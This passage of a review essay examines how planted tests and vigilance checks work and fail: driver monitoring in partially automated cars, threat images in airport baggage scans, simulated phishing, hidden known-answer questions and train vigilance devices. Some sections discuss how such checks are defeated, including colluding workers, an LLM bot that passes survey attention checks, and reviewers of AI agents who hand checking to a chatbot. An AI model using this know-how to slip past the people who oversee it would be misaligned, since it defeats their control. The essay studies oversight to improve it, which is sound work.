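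The NTSB blamed both drivers for relying too much on the automation and found that Ford's monitoring did not effectively prevent distraction. Ford told CNN, as KVIA reported, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Shepardson reports that the company also pointed to the Philadelphia driver's drinking and promised to take the recommendations seriously. Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism because the monitoring worked as Ford had designed it, and the NTSB was criticizing the design.

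### What crash records can show

These sources contain no crash figures that show whether better monitoring makes partial automation safer. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that automatically controlling speed and following distance may have safety benefits, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding automatic steering. Reagan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear whether people drive more safely with partial automation than without it.

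Comparing manufacturers does not help much either. Since 2021 American carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford had reported about 35. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83 percent of its reports came from that data. Ford's cars do not report whether an airbag has gone off, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. Much of the difference may therefore reflect how the two companies find out about crashes.

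Mileage figures do not solve this problem. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers passed one billion hands-free miles in 2026. But no reliable count of BlueCruise crashes exists to compare with that mileage, and hands-free mode works only on limited-access highways, which have the lowest rate of fatal crashes of any type of road.

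A better test would compare crash rates in the same car model before and after a change to its reminders. Researchers would need to know whether the automation was on and which reminders the driver had received. American rules do not require cars to record either of these, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to change this.

### Rules and ratings in late 2026

Europe regulates driver monitoring more strictly than the United States does. The European Union has required new models since 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The requirement covers manual driving as well as partial automation.

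Partial automation also needs approval under international rules. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved the supervised version of FSD under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. The process took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. According to Popa, the safety assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how well the monitoring performed.

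Safety ratings require more than the law in some respects. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which crash-tests and rates new cars, gives its top rating only to cars that have eye-tracking and meet requirements that address the weaknesses in Ford's 2022 system.

| | Ford's hands-free system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Reminder after 5 seconds | Reminder after 3 seconds |
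| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Warning after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the timer | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Drivers may learn the timing of the stricter rules too. If a 2-second look at the road clears the count completely, a driver who repeatedly looks away for just under 3 seconds and back for 2 could spend almost 60 percent of the time looking away. That is much better than 96 percent, and a 2-second look gives the driver a better chance of noticing a stopped car.

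The United States has no equivalent standard. IIHS and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports both rate partial automation. They have disagreed about some cars, but both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, detects whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it, and warns drivers sooner. It made similar recommendations to Ford for its new vehicles. NHTSA had presented early results of its own driver-monitoring research in November 2025 but had not set a standard.

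NHTSA has several open investigations of partial automation. According to Claims Journal, one covers 3.2 million Teslas and concerns how FSD performs in poor visibility, while another covers 2.9 million and concerns traffic violations. Both are mainly about how the car drives, but they are also relevant to monitoring because a driver has to watch more closely if the car may run a red light. Carscoops reports that American regulators have also escalated an investigation of BlueCruise.

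### Looser reminders or more steering

Volvo's 2018 update and Tesla's 2023 recall made driver reminders more insistent. But Bishop (2023) reports in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed that people with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience should not need reminders to hold the wheel. NHTSA looked into the plan to remove them.

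The road studies suggest that experience is a poor reason to relax the checks, even though experienced users know the system's habits and unnecessary reminders may teach people to answer without thinking. Drivers in the Tesla study let go of the wheel and looked away more as the month went on, and those whose reminders escalated had generally driven more miles with Autopilot than those whose reminders never did. Mueller and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, basing the timing of reminders on each driver's behaviour instead, so that someone who repeatedly ignores reminders would get earlier and faster ones.

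Another option is to leave drivers more to do. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the car, although the car kept less precisely to the middle of the lane. A driver who can feel the car wander has a reason to keep watching even if no sensor is checking. This benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel, and Ford recently extended hands-free driving to pickup trucks that are towing.

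## Airport records: threat images planted in baggage scans

Threat image projection plants images of threats in X-ray scans of baggage to test directly whether screeners, the security officers who inspect the scans, notice them. A camera in a car, by contrast, can record where a driver looks but not whether the driver has noticed the stopped truck ahead. Airports in many countries use threat image projection, and its records cover years of screeners' paid work. These records are good evidence of how well planted faults measure skill, but much weaker evidence that planting faults helps people find real ones.

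### What happens on the screen

The system keeps a library of X-ray pictures of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. As cabin bags pass through the machine, the software adds an item from the library, in a random position, to between 1 and 4 percent of the bag images. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the picture reappears without it and the screener inspects the bag again, in case it also contains a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who does not respond to a planted item in time gets a message saying they missed it.

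Screeners of hold baggage often work where they cannot see the passengers or their bags, so the software can show them a complete image of a bag that is not there. Experts can check these images beforehand and remove the unrealistic ones. They can also plant images of harmless bags to count false alarms. None of this works at a cabin checkpoint, where the screener can see that no such bag is on the belt.

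### How many images make a fair score

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software added a threat image to the scans of 2.9 percent of cabin bags. Screeners knew the software was monitoring them, and they usually moved to another position at the checkpoint after about 20 minutes.

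A screener's score is the hit rate, the share of planted items they find. Luck affects it, because one screener may get a bomb buried in a full suitcase while another gets the same bomb lying beside a belt in a tray. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. It ranges from 0, when the variation is all luck, to 1, when none of it is.

To estimate it, Buser and colleagues split each screener's images at random into two equal sets and calculated how closely the two hit rates agreed across all the screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. Half of the images make a less reliable test than all of them, so they corrected for length with the Spearman–Brown formula:

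r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, k is how many times longer the new test is, and r₂ is the reliability of the new test. In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling that number to 186 would raise the reliability to 2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7), or 0.82. Each further gain requires more images, and a reliability of 0.9 requires almost four times as many as 0.7. The formula's predictions closely matched the reliabilities the researchers measured with smaller and larger sets.

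| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw too few | Images needed, last half-year | Screeners who saw too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

The number of images needed doubled over the four years because hit rates rose. Average scores were below 90 percent for the first five half-years, then approached the maximum, where most screeners have similar scores. Measurement error fell, but the real differences between screeners shrank faster. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90 percent.

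Under guidelines for psychological tests, a reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but a score that has consequences for an individual needs at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. By the last half-year, four out of five screeners had seen too few images for their scores to reach even 0.7, partly because more screeners were spending time on other work or on machines outside the study.

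The scores are also less precise than the reliability figures may suggest. A screener who finds 80 percent of planted items in the long run will, by chance alone, score between 72 and 88 percent on most sets of 100 images. If the pass mark were 75 percent, that screener would fail about one time in eleven.

More threat images do not make individual screeners' scores much more reliable if the images are too easy. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared scores from even and odd days. For 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months, because nearly all of them scored close to the maximum. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The hold images were harder, and experts had combined each bomb with eight bags of graded difficulty.

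Hofer and Schwaninger also found that some cabin screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted item, while one did so for 19 percent of such bags. A hit rate therefore reflects both a screener's skill and their willingness to flag bags. Suppose two screeners each find 85 percent of planted items, but the first flags 2 percent of harmless bags and the second flags 15 percent. The first screener's sensitivity, d′, is about 3.1, and the second's is about 2.1.

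Some of the four-year rise in hit rates could have come from screeners becoming more willing to reject bags. Buser and colleagues could not correct for this because the airport's system gave only total counts of the other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were for large bottles of liquid or laptops left in bags.

### Planted images and covert tests

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting planted images rather than real prohibited items. Airports can check for this with covert tests, in which someone working for the airport tries to take a prohibited item through security. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the quality-control team chose the items and hiding places, recorded whether the screener found the item, and discussed the result with the staff involved.

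The researchers compared the results of 1,184 covert tests at X-ray positions (1,194 elsewhere in the paper) with the same screeners' scores on planted images. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the tests, and those with higher scores found it more often. The odds of finding the item were 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in score, according to the results table. The text gives 1.48, but the table's figure agrees with the coefficient printed beside it.

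A screener with a 79 percent chance of finding the item has odds of about 3.8 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.46 gives 5.5 to 1, or a chance of 85 percent. A screener one standard deviation below would have a chance of about 72 percent. These differences are large enough to matter to an airport, but the difficulty of the test mattered more. The odds of finding the item in the hardest category were about an eighth of those in the easiest.

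The scores included images from the six months after each covert test as well as the six months before, so they did not strictly predict the results. A screener who failed a test and then discussed it with the quality-control team may have been more careful afterwards. This would probably have weakened the relationship between scores and test results, since some people who failed would then have scored well.

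Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Buser and colleagues cite work by Mitroff and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.31 between planted-image scores and covert tests in one dataset and none in another. In a small 1998 comparison at Reno, Nevada, covert testers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took the five screeners with the best planted-image scores and the five with the worst, and checked how well they found physical test objects. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) later investigated this comparison.

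Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the testers, alleged that an FAA manager had told him to leave out of the study a screener who scored among the worst on planted images but did exceptionally well with real objects. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had excluded her. The study was still weak, because the screening company had collected the planted-image scores long before the covert tests. The Inspector General gave more weight to a 2000 FAA evaluation that supported using the system as an additional measure of skill, but insisted that the system could not replace covert tests.

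The four-year study is much stronger than either of these, although it covers only one airport. It supports using the scores to compare screeners or to follow a group over time, but not reading a score of 90 percent as a 90 percent chance of stopping a real bomb.

### Why planted threats are easier to find

Covert testers choose how hard to make their tests, so their choices partly explain the gap between scores on planted images and results in covert tests. Planted images also tend to be easy to spot because the software places the threat at random instead of choosing a good hiding place, as a smuggler would.

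In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 planted images from the airport's machines. The screeners judged that 24 percent of the images contained artefacts, visible signs that software had added the item, and that 26 percent showed an unrealistic scenario. In some images with artefacts, a bomb seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe. In others, the item lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The unrealistic scenarios included a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34 percent of the images.

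Most of the problems came from trays of loose items such as shoes, jackets and keys. The software produced an artefact or an unrealistic scenario in 65 percent of the images where it projected the threat onto a tray, compared with 8 percent where it used a bag or suitcase.

Recognisable images could inflate scores and teach screeners to look for signs of the software instead of weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested how much recognisability matters in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. They showed the same 600 bags, with and without the planted item, to 83 other screeners. Screeners found items at odd angles more easily. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to find the item before noticing that its position is impossible.

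The odd angles had a small effect. The researchers estimate that without them, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 percent of planted items instead of 11.7 percent. Leaving out the images of simple, uncluttered baggage lowered the detection rate much more, by about 10 percentage points. The scores are therefore too high mainly because the software often plants items where they are easy to find. The estimate for odd angles comes from a statistical model that assumes which image features cause which others, so an experiment that varied the angles directly would be more convincing.

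Both studies recommend planting more items in bags of at least medium complexity. The 2022 study adds that some should still go into trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to the trays. If an airport planted only realistic, well-hidden bombs, its screeners could start to miss guns lying in plain view.

### Timing, repetition and the false all-clear

Early versions of the system were easy to game. According to the Inspector General, some projected images at set intervals, so screeners could work out when the next one was due. Some projected a threat when the machine was empty, or a threat larger than the bag. By 2002 engineers had largely fixed these faults.

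Repetition is harder to avoid, because every image library is finite. The University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) describes laboratory experiments in which the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues had people search cluttered displays for members of a category, such as knives. Detection improved while the same targets reappeared, then dropped sharply when new targets from the same category replaced them. British aviation security had already seen this pattern in its screeners, whose scores rose steadily while a set of test images stayed in use and fell when new images arrived.

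The screeners had apparently learned the particular pictures, which would not help them find a knife they had never seen. Smith recommended almost never repeating test images. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport screening after the attacks of September 2001, responded by enlarging its library. According to its web page *Covert Testing*, the library holds tens of thousands of images, and the agency regularly adds more based on intelligence about new threats.

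Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied probably rarely saw the same planted picture again. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. The average screener saw about 690 planted images a year, so each picture would have appeared roughly once every three years, each time in a different bag. But each weapon was shown in four pictures taken from different angles, so a screener would have seen the same weapon at least once a year on average. The researchers list familiarity as one possible reason for the rise in scores, along with experience, training and better selection of staff, but they cannot separate these causes with their data.

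A screener who presses the button and is told that the bag contains no planted item may also wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Experience almost always supports this conclusion, because real bombs are so rare that nearly all the bombs screeners see are planted. But the message should make a screener more worried, since a suspicious object that the software did not add must really be in the bag. Screeners can make a similar mistake after a correct detection if they treat the bag as finished and only glance at the picture when it reappears.

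Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests to counter the false all-clear, because such tests expose screeners to threats that the software did not plant. Their analysis of one airport, though, included only about one covert test for every 1,000 planted images, and the average screener in it had two or three covert tests in four years.

### Scores with consequences

European Union rules require low scorers to retrain, and at many airports they must also pass a test of X-ray interpretation before returning to screening. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

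Rewards and penalties based on the hit rate are meant to deter skimming, but they also encourage screeners to flag more bags, because the hit rate ignores false alarms. The immediate message limits this a little, since a screener who presses the button too often sees repeated false alarms and holds up the queue. To reward skill alone, an airport would also have to count wrongly flagged bags.

An unreliable score also does more harm when it has consequences for screeners. Some airports judge screeners month by month. With the average number of threat images at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, a monthly score in the first half-year would have had a reliability of only about 0.6. Retraining screeners after one bad month would have included many who were just unlucky and missed many who were weak.

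Fox News reported that 501 of the 830 security officers at Orlando International Airport failed the planted-image test in a single June, according to a TSA memorandum obtained by the Orlando Sentinel. This 60 percent failure rate suggests a serious weakness if the images were fair and each officer saw enough of them. If the airport had just received a batch of much harder images, the rate could instead reflect the same kind of drop that British officials saw.

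### Whether planting raises detection of real threats

The TSA's page *Threat Image Projection* explains that the system projects threats "so our security officers remain focused and attentive." The evidence from covert tests does not establish that the system achieves this purpose, because it compares one screener with another. Screeners with good eyesight and long experience will tend to find both planted and real items, even if planting has no effect on anyone.

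The prevalence effect gives some reason to expect planted images to help, but experiments on it typically compare a target rate of 50 percent with one of about 2 percent, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes. Threat image projection raises the rate from almost nothing to between 1 and 4 percent, which researchers would still call low. Rare targets make screeners reluctant to report a threat, and much of that reluctance may therefore remain.

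European regulators use breaks as well as planted images to keep screeners attentive. Screeners may normally view images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes without viewing any, according to rules quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security. Planting might slow any decline in attention within those 20 minutes, but testing this would also require records of shifts without planting.

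*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes a before-and-after trial that the FAA planned for a new checked-baggage scanner at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. Newly trained screeners would take a test away from the checkpoint, work for eight hours without planted images and then for two weeks with them, and take a second test. The researchers would then track them for up to two more months, showing planted images less often.

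Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. The plan describes no comparison group working without planted images, so any improvement could have come from two weeks of practice in a new job. Cormier and Fobes acknowledged that they might not be able to separate learning from motivation. A test away from the checkpoint can show whether screeners have become more skilled, but not whether they are more alert during an ordinary shift. To meet the minimum standard for success, screeners had to do about as well on the second test as on the first. The document is a plan and contains no results.

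The British records come closest to a real before-and-after comparison, and they are discouraging. Screeners' scores dropped sharply when the planted images changed, which suggests that much of the earlier improvement was limited to the old images. If screeners had learned to recognise weapons in general, their scores should have held up. The drop does not rule out a gain in alertness, which would have raised scores on both old and new images.

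American airports stopped planting threat images after the attacks of September 2001 because of concern about delays, and started again in 2003 with a much larger image library. Comparing records from before and after the gap would mean little, because by then the government had taken over screening and replaced much of the screeners' training and procedures.

The main obstacle to a better study is that planted images are both the treatment and the measuring instrument. An airport that stops planting them loses the scores that would show whether its screeners got worse. It could compare checkpoints that plant items in 1 percent of bags with others that use 4 percent, and would soon have thousands of responses from each, but this would only show whether more planting helps screeners find planted items. To learn whether planting helps them find real threats, the airport would have to randomly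 assign screeners to work with or without planted images and give both groups covert tests.

Suppose that planting threat images raises the share of smuggled items found from 79 to 84 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain at the usual level of statistical significance, such a trial would need about 940 covert tests in each group, or nearly 1,900 in all. Buser and colleagues had 1,184 from four years at a large checkpoint operation, and every screener in their study worked with planted images.

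## Field trials of planted tests in office and online work

Employers test their staff with simulated phishing, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans. Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain people's passwords or make them open harmful files. In a simulation, the employer sends harmless imitations and records who falls for them.

These trials are large, often randomised, and run for weeks or months while people do their ordinary jobs. An employer can leave some staff untested for comparison, which the airport studies did not do. The people tested are not supervising a machine. Looking for attacks is not their main job either, and in that respect they are more like an engineer who approves an AI agent's commands between other tasks than a sonar operator on watch.

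### The lesson after a failure

An employee who falls for a fake email usually sees a web page explaining the mistake, a practice known as embedded training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested it on 14,733 employees of a large company, each of whom received eight fake emails over 15 months. A random half saw a training page whenever they took a dangerous step, such as typing a password into the fake website, and the rest saw none.

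The group with the training page did worse, taking the dangerous step on about 4.6 percent of emails (2,730 times), compared with about 3.7 percent (2,155 times) in the other group. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

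Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They analysed a randomised trial of 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, who received one fake email in each of eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson after clicking the link, while a control group saw only an error page. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the lesson groups than in the control group.

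The wording of the email mattered far more. 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 percent of staff failed at least once.

More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of the lessons. Staff who completed an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than those who started one without finishing. The difference may partly reflect the kind of person who finishes a lesson, although people who completed a static page showed no such advantage.

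Teaching people before the test did not clearly help either. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm to lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training, and then sent each one a fake email. About 10.5 percent of trained staff clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of untrained staff. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Ho and colleagues found.

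In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which part of the practice works. They sent 4,554 employees of a Swiss company three fake emails in six weeks. Some of those who failed saw a lesson immediately. Others received only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed. The table covers people who failed at least one test.

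| What followed a failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning worked about as well as the lesson, and Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, not the content. Their interviews support this. One employee said of the training page, "I closed it as soon as I knew it was a phishing email test." But the warning also carried a threat and went to the manager, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of deterrence. The difference in the last column is based on very few people: ten in the control group, one in the lesson group and two in the warning group.

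Compulsory training did not measurably improve results among people who had failed twice. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email did not increase reporting or reduce failures.

### Whether being tested helps

The trials above tested every participant, so they measure only the effect of what follows a test. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) included an untested comparison group in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*. They divided 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs into four groups. One received a fake email asking for a password and, at the end of the day, a short message saying it had been fake. Another received three emails of advice over the following weeks, a third received both, and a fourth neither. Forty days after the first fake email, all four groups received a new fake email.

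Among employees who had received no earlier test or advice, 22 percent gave a password, compared with 16 percent after advice alone, 14 percent after a test alone, and 13 percent after both. After the first test, everyone in the group was told that it had been a test, whether or not they had failed, but the message did not explain how to recognise phishing. The improvement after a test alone therefore came from the test and the message, without a lesson. Baillon and colleagues could not rule out deterrence, because employees may have realised that their employer could see who gave away a password.

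This is good evidence that one test can make people more careful for at least 40 days. The effect of repeated tests over months is less certain. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) still calls the value of phishing simulation training "hotly-debated".

Click rates often fall as a testing programme continues. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 campaigns and nearly 3 million fake emails. The median click rate was 25.1 percent in an institution's first five campaigns and 13.4 percent after its tenth. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies through a year of roughly monthly tests, with compulsory training after each failure. The failure rate halved within six months.

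Neither result has an untested comparison group, so better email filters, staff turnover or easier tests could explain part of the fall. In the European programme, the share of people who fell for an email ranged from none to 36 percent depending on the template, so a change in the mix of templates could have altered the monthly rate as much as learning did.

Failing a test may also make people more likely to fail the next one. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance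 of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

The increase was larger when the next email used similar tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. Hydari and colleagues suggest that failing without consequences may embolden people. However, clicks were not randomly assigned, and everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so the data cannot show whether clicking or the lesson caused the increase.

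Staff show little sign of tiring of the tests. In Lain and colleagues' 15-month trial, employees kept reporting fake emails at a steady rate. At UC San Diego Health, staff completed 23 percent of first lessons and 24 percent of later ones.

### What fewer clicks can hide

Staff may click less only because they have become suspicious of all email, so an employer also has to count false alarms, meaning genuine emails that staff ignore or report. During the 15-month trial, employees reported 7,191 emails that were not tests, and about half of these were harmless. The researchers considered this manageable because software sorted most of the reports. But nobody compared false alarms between tested and untested staff, so the Dutch result could come from greater suspicion of all email, better recognition of phishing, or both.

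Colleagues can also warn one another. Baillon and colleagues assigned whole organisational units to the same group to limit this, but untested staff could still read a notice that one division posted about the first fake email. Excluding that division raised the estimated benefit of the earlier test from 8 to 11 percentage points. Tóth and colleagues split staff into 30 groups and varied when the emails arrived, so that one person's warning would be less useful to others.

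Sometimes the employer reveals the test. In the 15-month trial, a randomly chosen two-thirds of staff saw a warning banner on the fake emails and clicked only about a third as often as the rest. But the company did not put the banner on real emails that its filter flagged as suspicious, so some staff may have learned that the banner meant a test.

Like the airport scores, these results show how people respond to further tests, not to real attacks.

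### Known-answer questions in online work

Companies that pay people online to label images or text use a similar check. An expert labels a small set of items beforehand, and the company mixes them at random into each worker's task. Workers cannot tell which items have known answers, so their accuracy on those items gives an estimate of their accuracy on the rest.

How much careless work hidden questions catch depends on how many there are and how careless the worker is. Suppose a careful worker answers 95 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a guess is right half the time. The table shows how often three invented workers would score at least 80 percent, the pass mark.

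| Worker | True accuracy | Passes with 5 hidden questions | Passes with 20 hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | 95% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Guesses on half of the items | 72.5% | 58% | 32% |
| Guesses on every item | 50% | 19% | Under 1% |

Five test questions catch most workers who guess throughout, but they miss more than half of those who guess on every other item. Twenty questions do much better, but the company must pay each worker for 20 answers it already has. Partial inattention is the more likely problem in a reviewer who starts the day carefully and later skims.

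Removing workers who fail the hidden questions improves the data by selecting better workers, even if nobody becomes more attentive. If four-fifths of the workforce are careful and the rest guess on everything, 86 percent of the answers are correct. Excluding everyone who fails the five-question check raises this to 93 percent.

Hidden questions may also improve workers' answers to the other questions, through deterrence and feedback. To measure these effects, a company would have to randomly assign workers to tasks with or without hidden questions, then have experts grade everyone's answers, including those of workers who failed the hidden questions.

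Selection is also less useful when someone supervises an AI agent's actions as they happen. A labelling company can discard a careless worker's answers and pay someone else to redo them, but an employer who discovers that a reviewer was skimming may be too late to recover files the reviewer let the agent delete.

Workers can defeat hidden checks by telling each other which images they have seen. Suppose a company shows each of 10,000 ordinary images to three people but shows the same 100 images with known answers to everyone. If ten workers keep a shared list, any image that more than three of them have seen must be a check. They can then answer the checks carefully, guess on the rest, and still get excellent scores. The company can prevent this by using different checks for each worker, but it then needs far more expert labels.

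### When a machine takes the check

Online surveys use attention checks that require reading but no expert knowledge. For example, one line in a long list of opinions may tell the respondent to choose "strongly disagree". Someone who clicks without reading will probably fail, but a language model will not.

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI program that answers surveys by itself. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which included instructions to follow, logic puzzles, and questions designed to expose machines. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person.

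Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood's article and two related ones overstate the danger and treat separate risks as the same. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply. One member of the group works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another has advised it. Still, Westwood's experiment only shows what a machine can do and doesn't measure how many respondents use one.

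Raising the pass mark would make the problem worse, because it would reject careful people more often than programs. If a researcher accepted only perfect scores on 20 checks, a careful person who gets 95 percent of checks right would have a 36 percent chance of passing, while a program that gets 99.8 percent right would have a 96 percent chance.

How much it matters if an AI does the task instead of the person depends on what the employer or researcher wants from that person. If an AI assistant spots a phishing email before the employee does, the attack still fails and the employer loses nothing. But a survey researcher wants to know what people think, so a machine's answer is useless even if it is coherent.

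A company that asks someone to review an AI agent's work needs that person to catch faults the agent misses. A reviewer could instead paste every command into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The reviewer would score well on planted faults of the kinds the chatbot recognises, but faults that both the agent and the chatbot overlook would still get through. Such faults are most likely if both run on the same model.

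Planted faults can reveal this kind of delegation only if a careful person can find them and the chatbot cannot. Such faults will probably become harder to make as models improve. The alternative is to control where people do the checking. This is easier in airports, because a screener works at a fixed machine among colleagues, whereas an online worker can open a chatbot in another window.

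## Accident reports: checks answered by reflex, switched off or mistaken for real

Accident reports leave out a check's successes, which field trials record along with its failures. The reports can still show how a check fails, often second by second, because trains and test cars record what their operators did.

### Train drivers who answered alerts while drowsy or asleep

A vigilance device is a presence check that stops a train if the driver no longer responds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes a typical one in *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66, at Jumperkine, Western Australia* (2024). A timer runs for 40 seconds, then a warning light comes on, and a warning sound follows 10 seconds later. If the driver does nothing for another 10 seconds, the device brakes the train to a stop. The driver can reset the timer by pressing a button or by moving the throttle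 or the brakes.

These devices are good at stopping a train whose driver has collapsed, and drivers say the alerts can wake them. But at about 2 am one morning in December 2019, a freight train with a working device passed a red signal near Jumperkine at 72 kilometres an hour and hit the back of a stationary grain train. The driver, who died, had probably slept too little and had just passed 33 consecutive green signals over more than two hours.

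Early in the trip, the driver usually pressed the button while only the light was on. In the 35 minutes before the red signal, most presses came after the sound had started. In the last six of those minutes, the train recorded no driver action except pressing the button.

The device would have been too slow even if the driver had passed out. The last press came about 20 seconds before the red signal, so the brakes would have come on about 40 seconds after the signal. By the ATSB's timings, that is roughly when the driver saw the other train and braked hard, 12 seconds before the collision.

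Another driver for the same company, Pacific National, had passed a red signal at Beckwith four months earlier. The company's investigators concluded that this driver was probably asleep but had kept answering the alerts, though in the last few minutes the driver answered only after the sound began.

ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains MO5519A and MO5519B, at Finucane Island Balloon Loop* (2024) describes a similar case near Port Hedland. In March 2024, the driver of an iron-ore train answered four audible alerts as the train slowly approached another. The last alert came 14 seconds before the trains collided at 12 kilometres an hour. The driver remembered none of the alerts. The driver had been sleeping badly, with the light on, after two spider bites, but reported feeling wide awake that night, so a rule that tired drivers should report themselves would not have helped.

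After a 1990 collision at Sugar Valley, Georgia, the NTSB drew on expert evidence that a sleeping person can recognise a familiar light or sound and respond by reflex. The device's flickering light was bright enough to see through closed eyelids and may have led the driver to touch a switch without fully waking. Haworth and colleagues studied Australian freight drivers in 1998 and heard that some pressed an imaginary button in the car on the way home from work.

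In all three Australian cases, drivers were slow to answer before the accident. In Jenkins's experiment with a flashing light, people who responded slowly to the light also missed more signals, which suggests that this delay is informative. But a vigilance device treats a press after 59 seconds just like a press after 41. A device that tracked response times could step in earlier, although a railway would first need to know how often alert drivers also wait for the sound.

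### Random timing and varied responses

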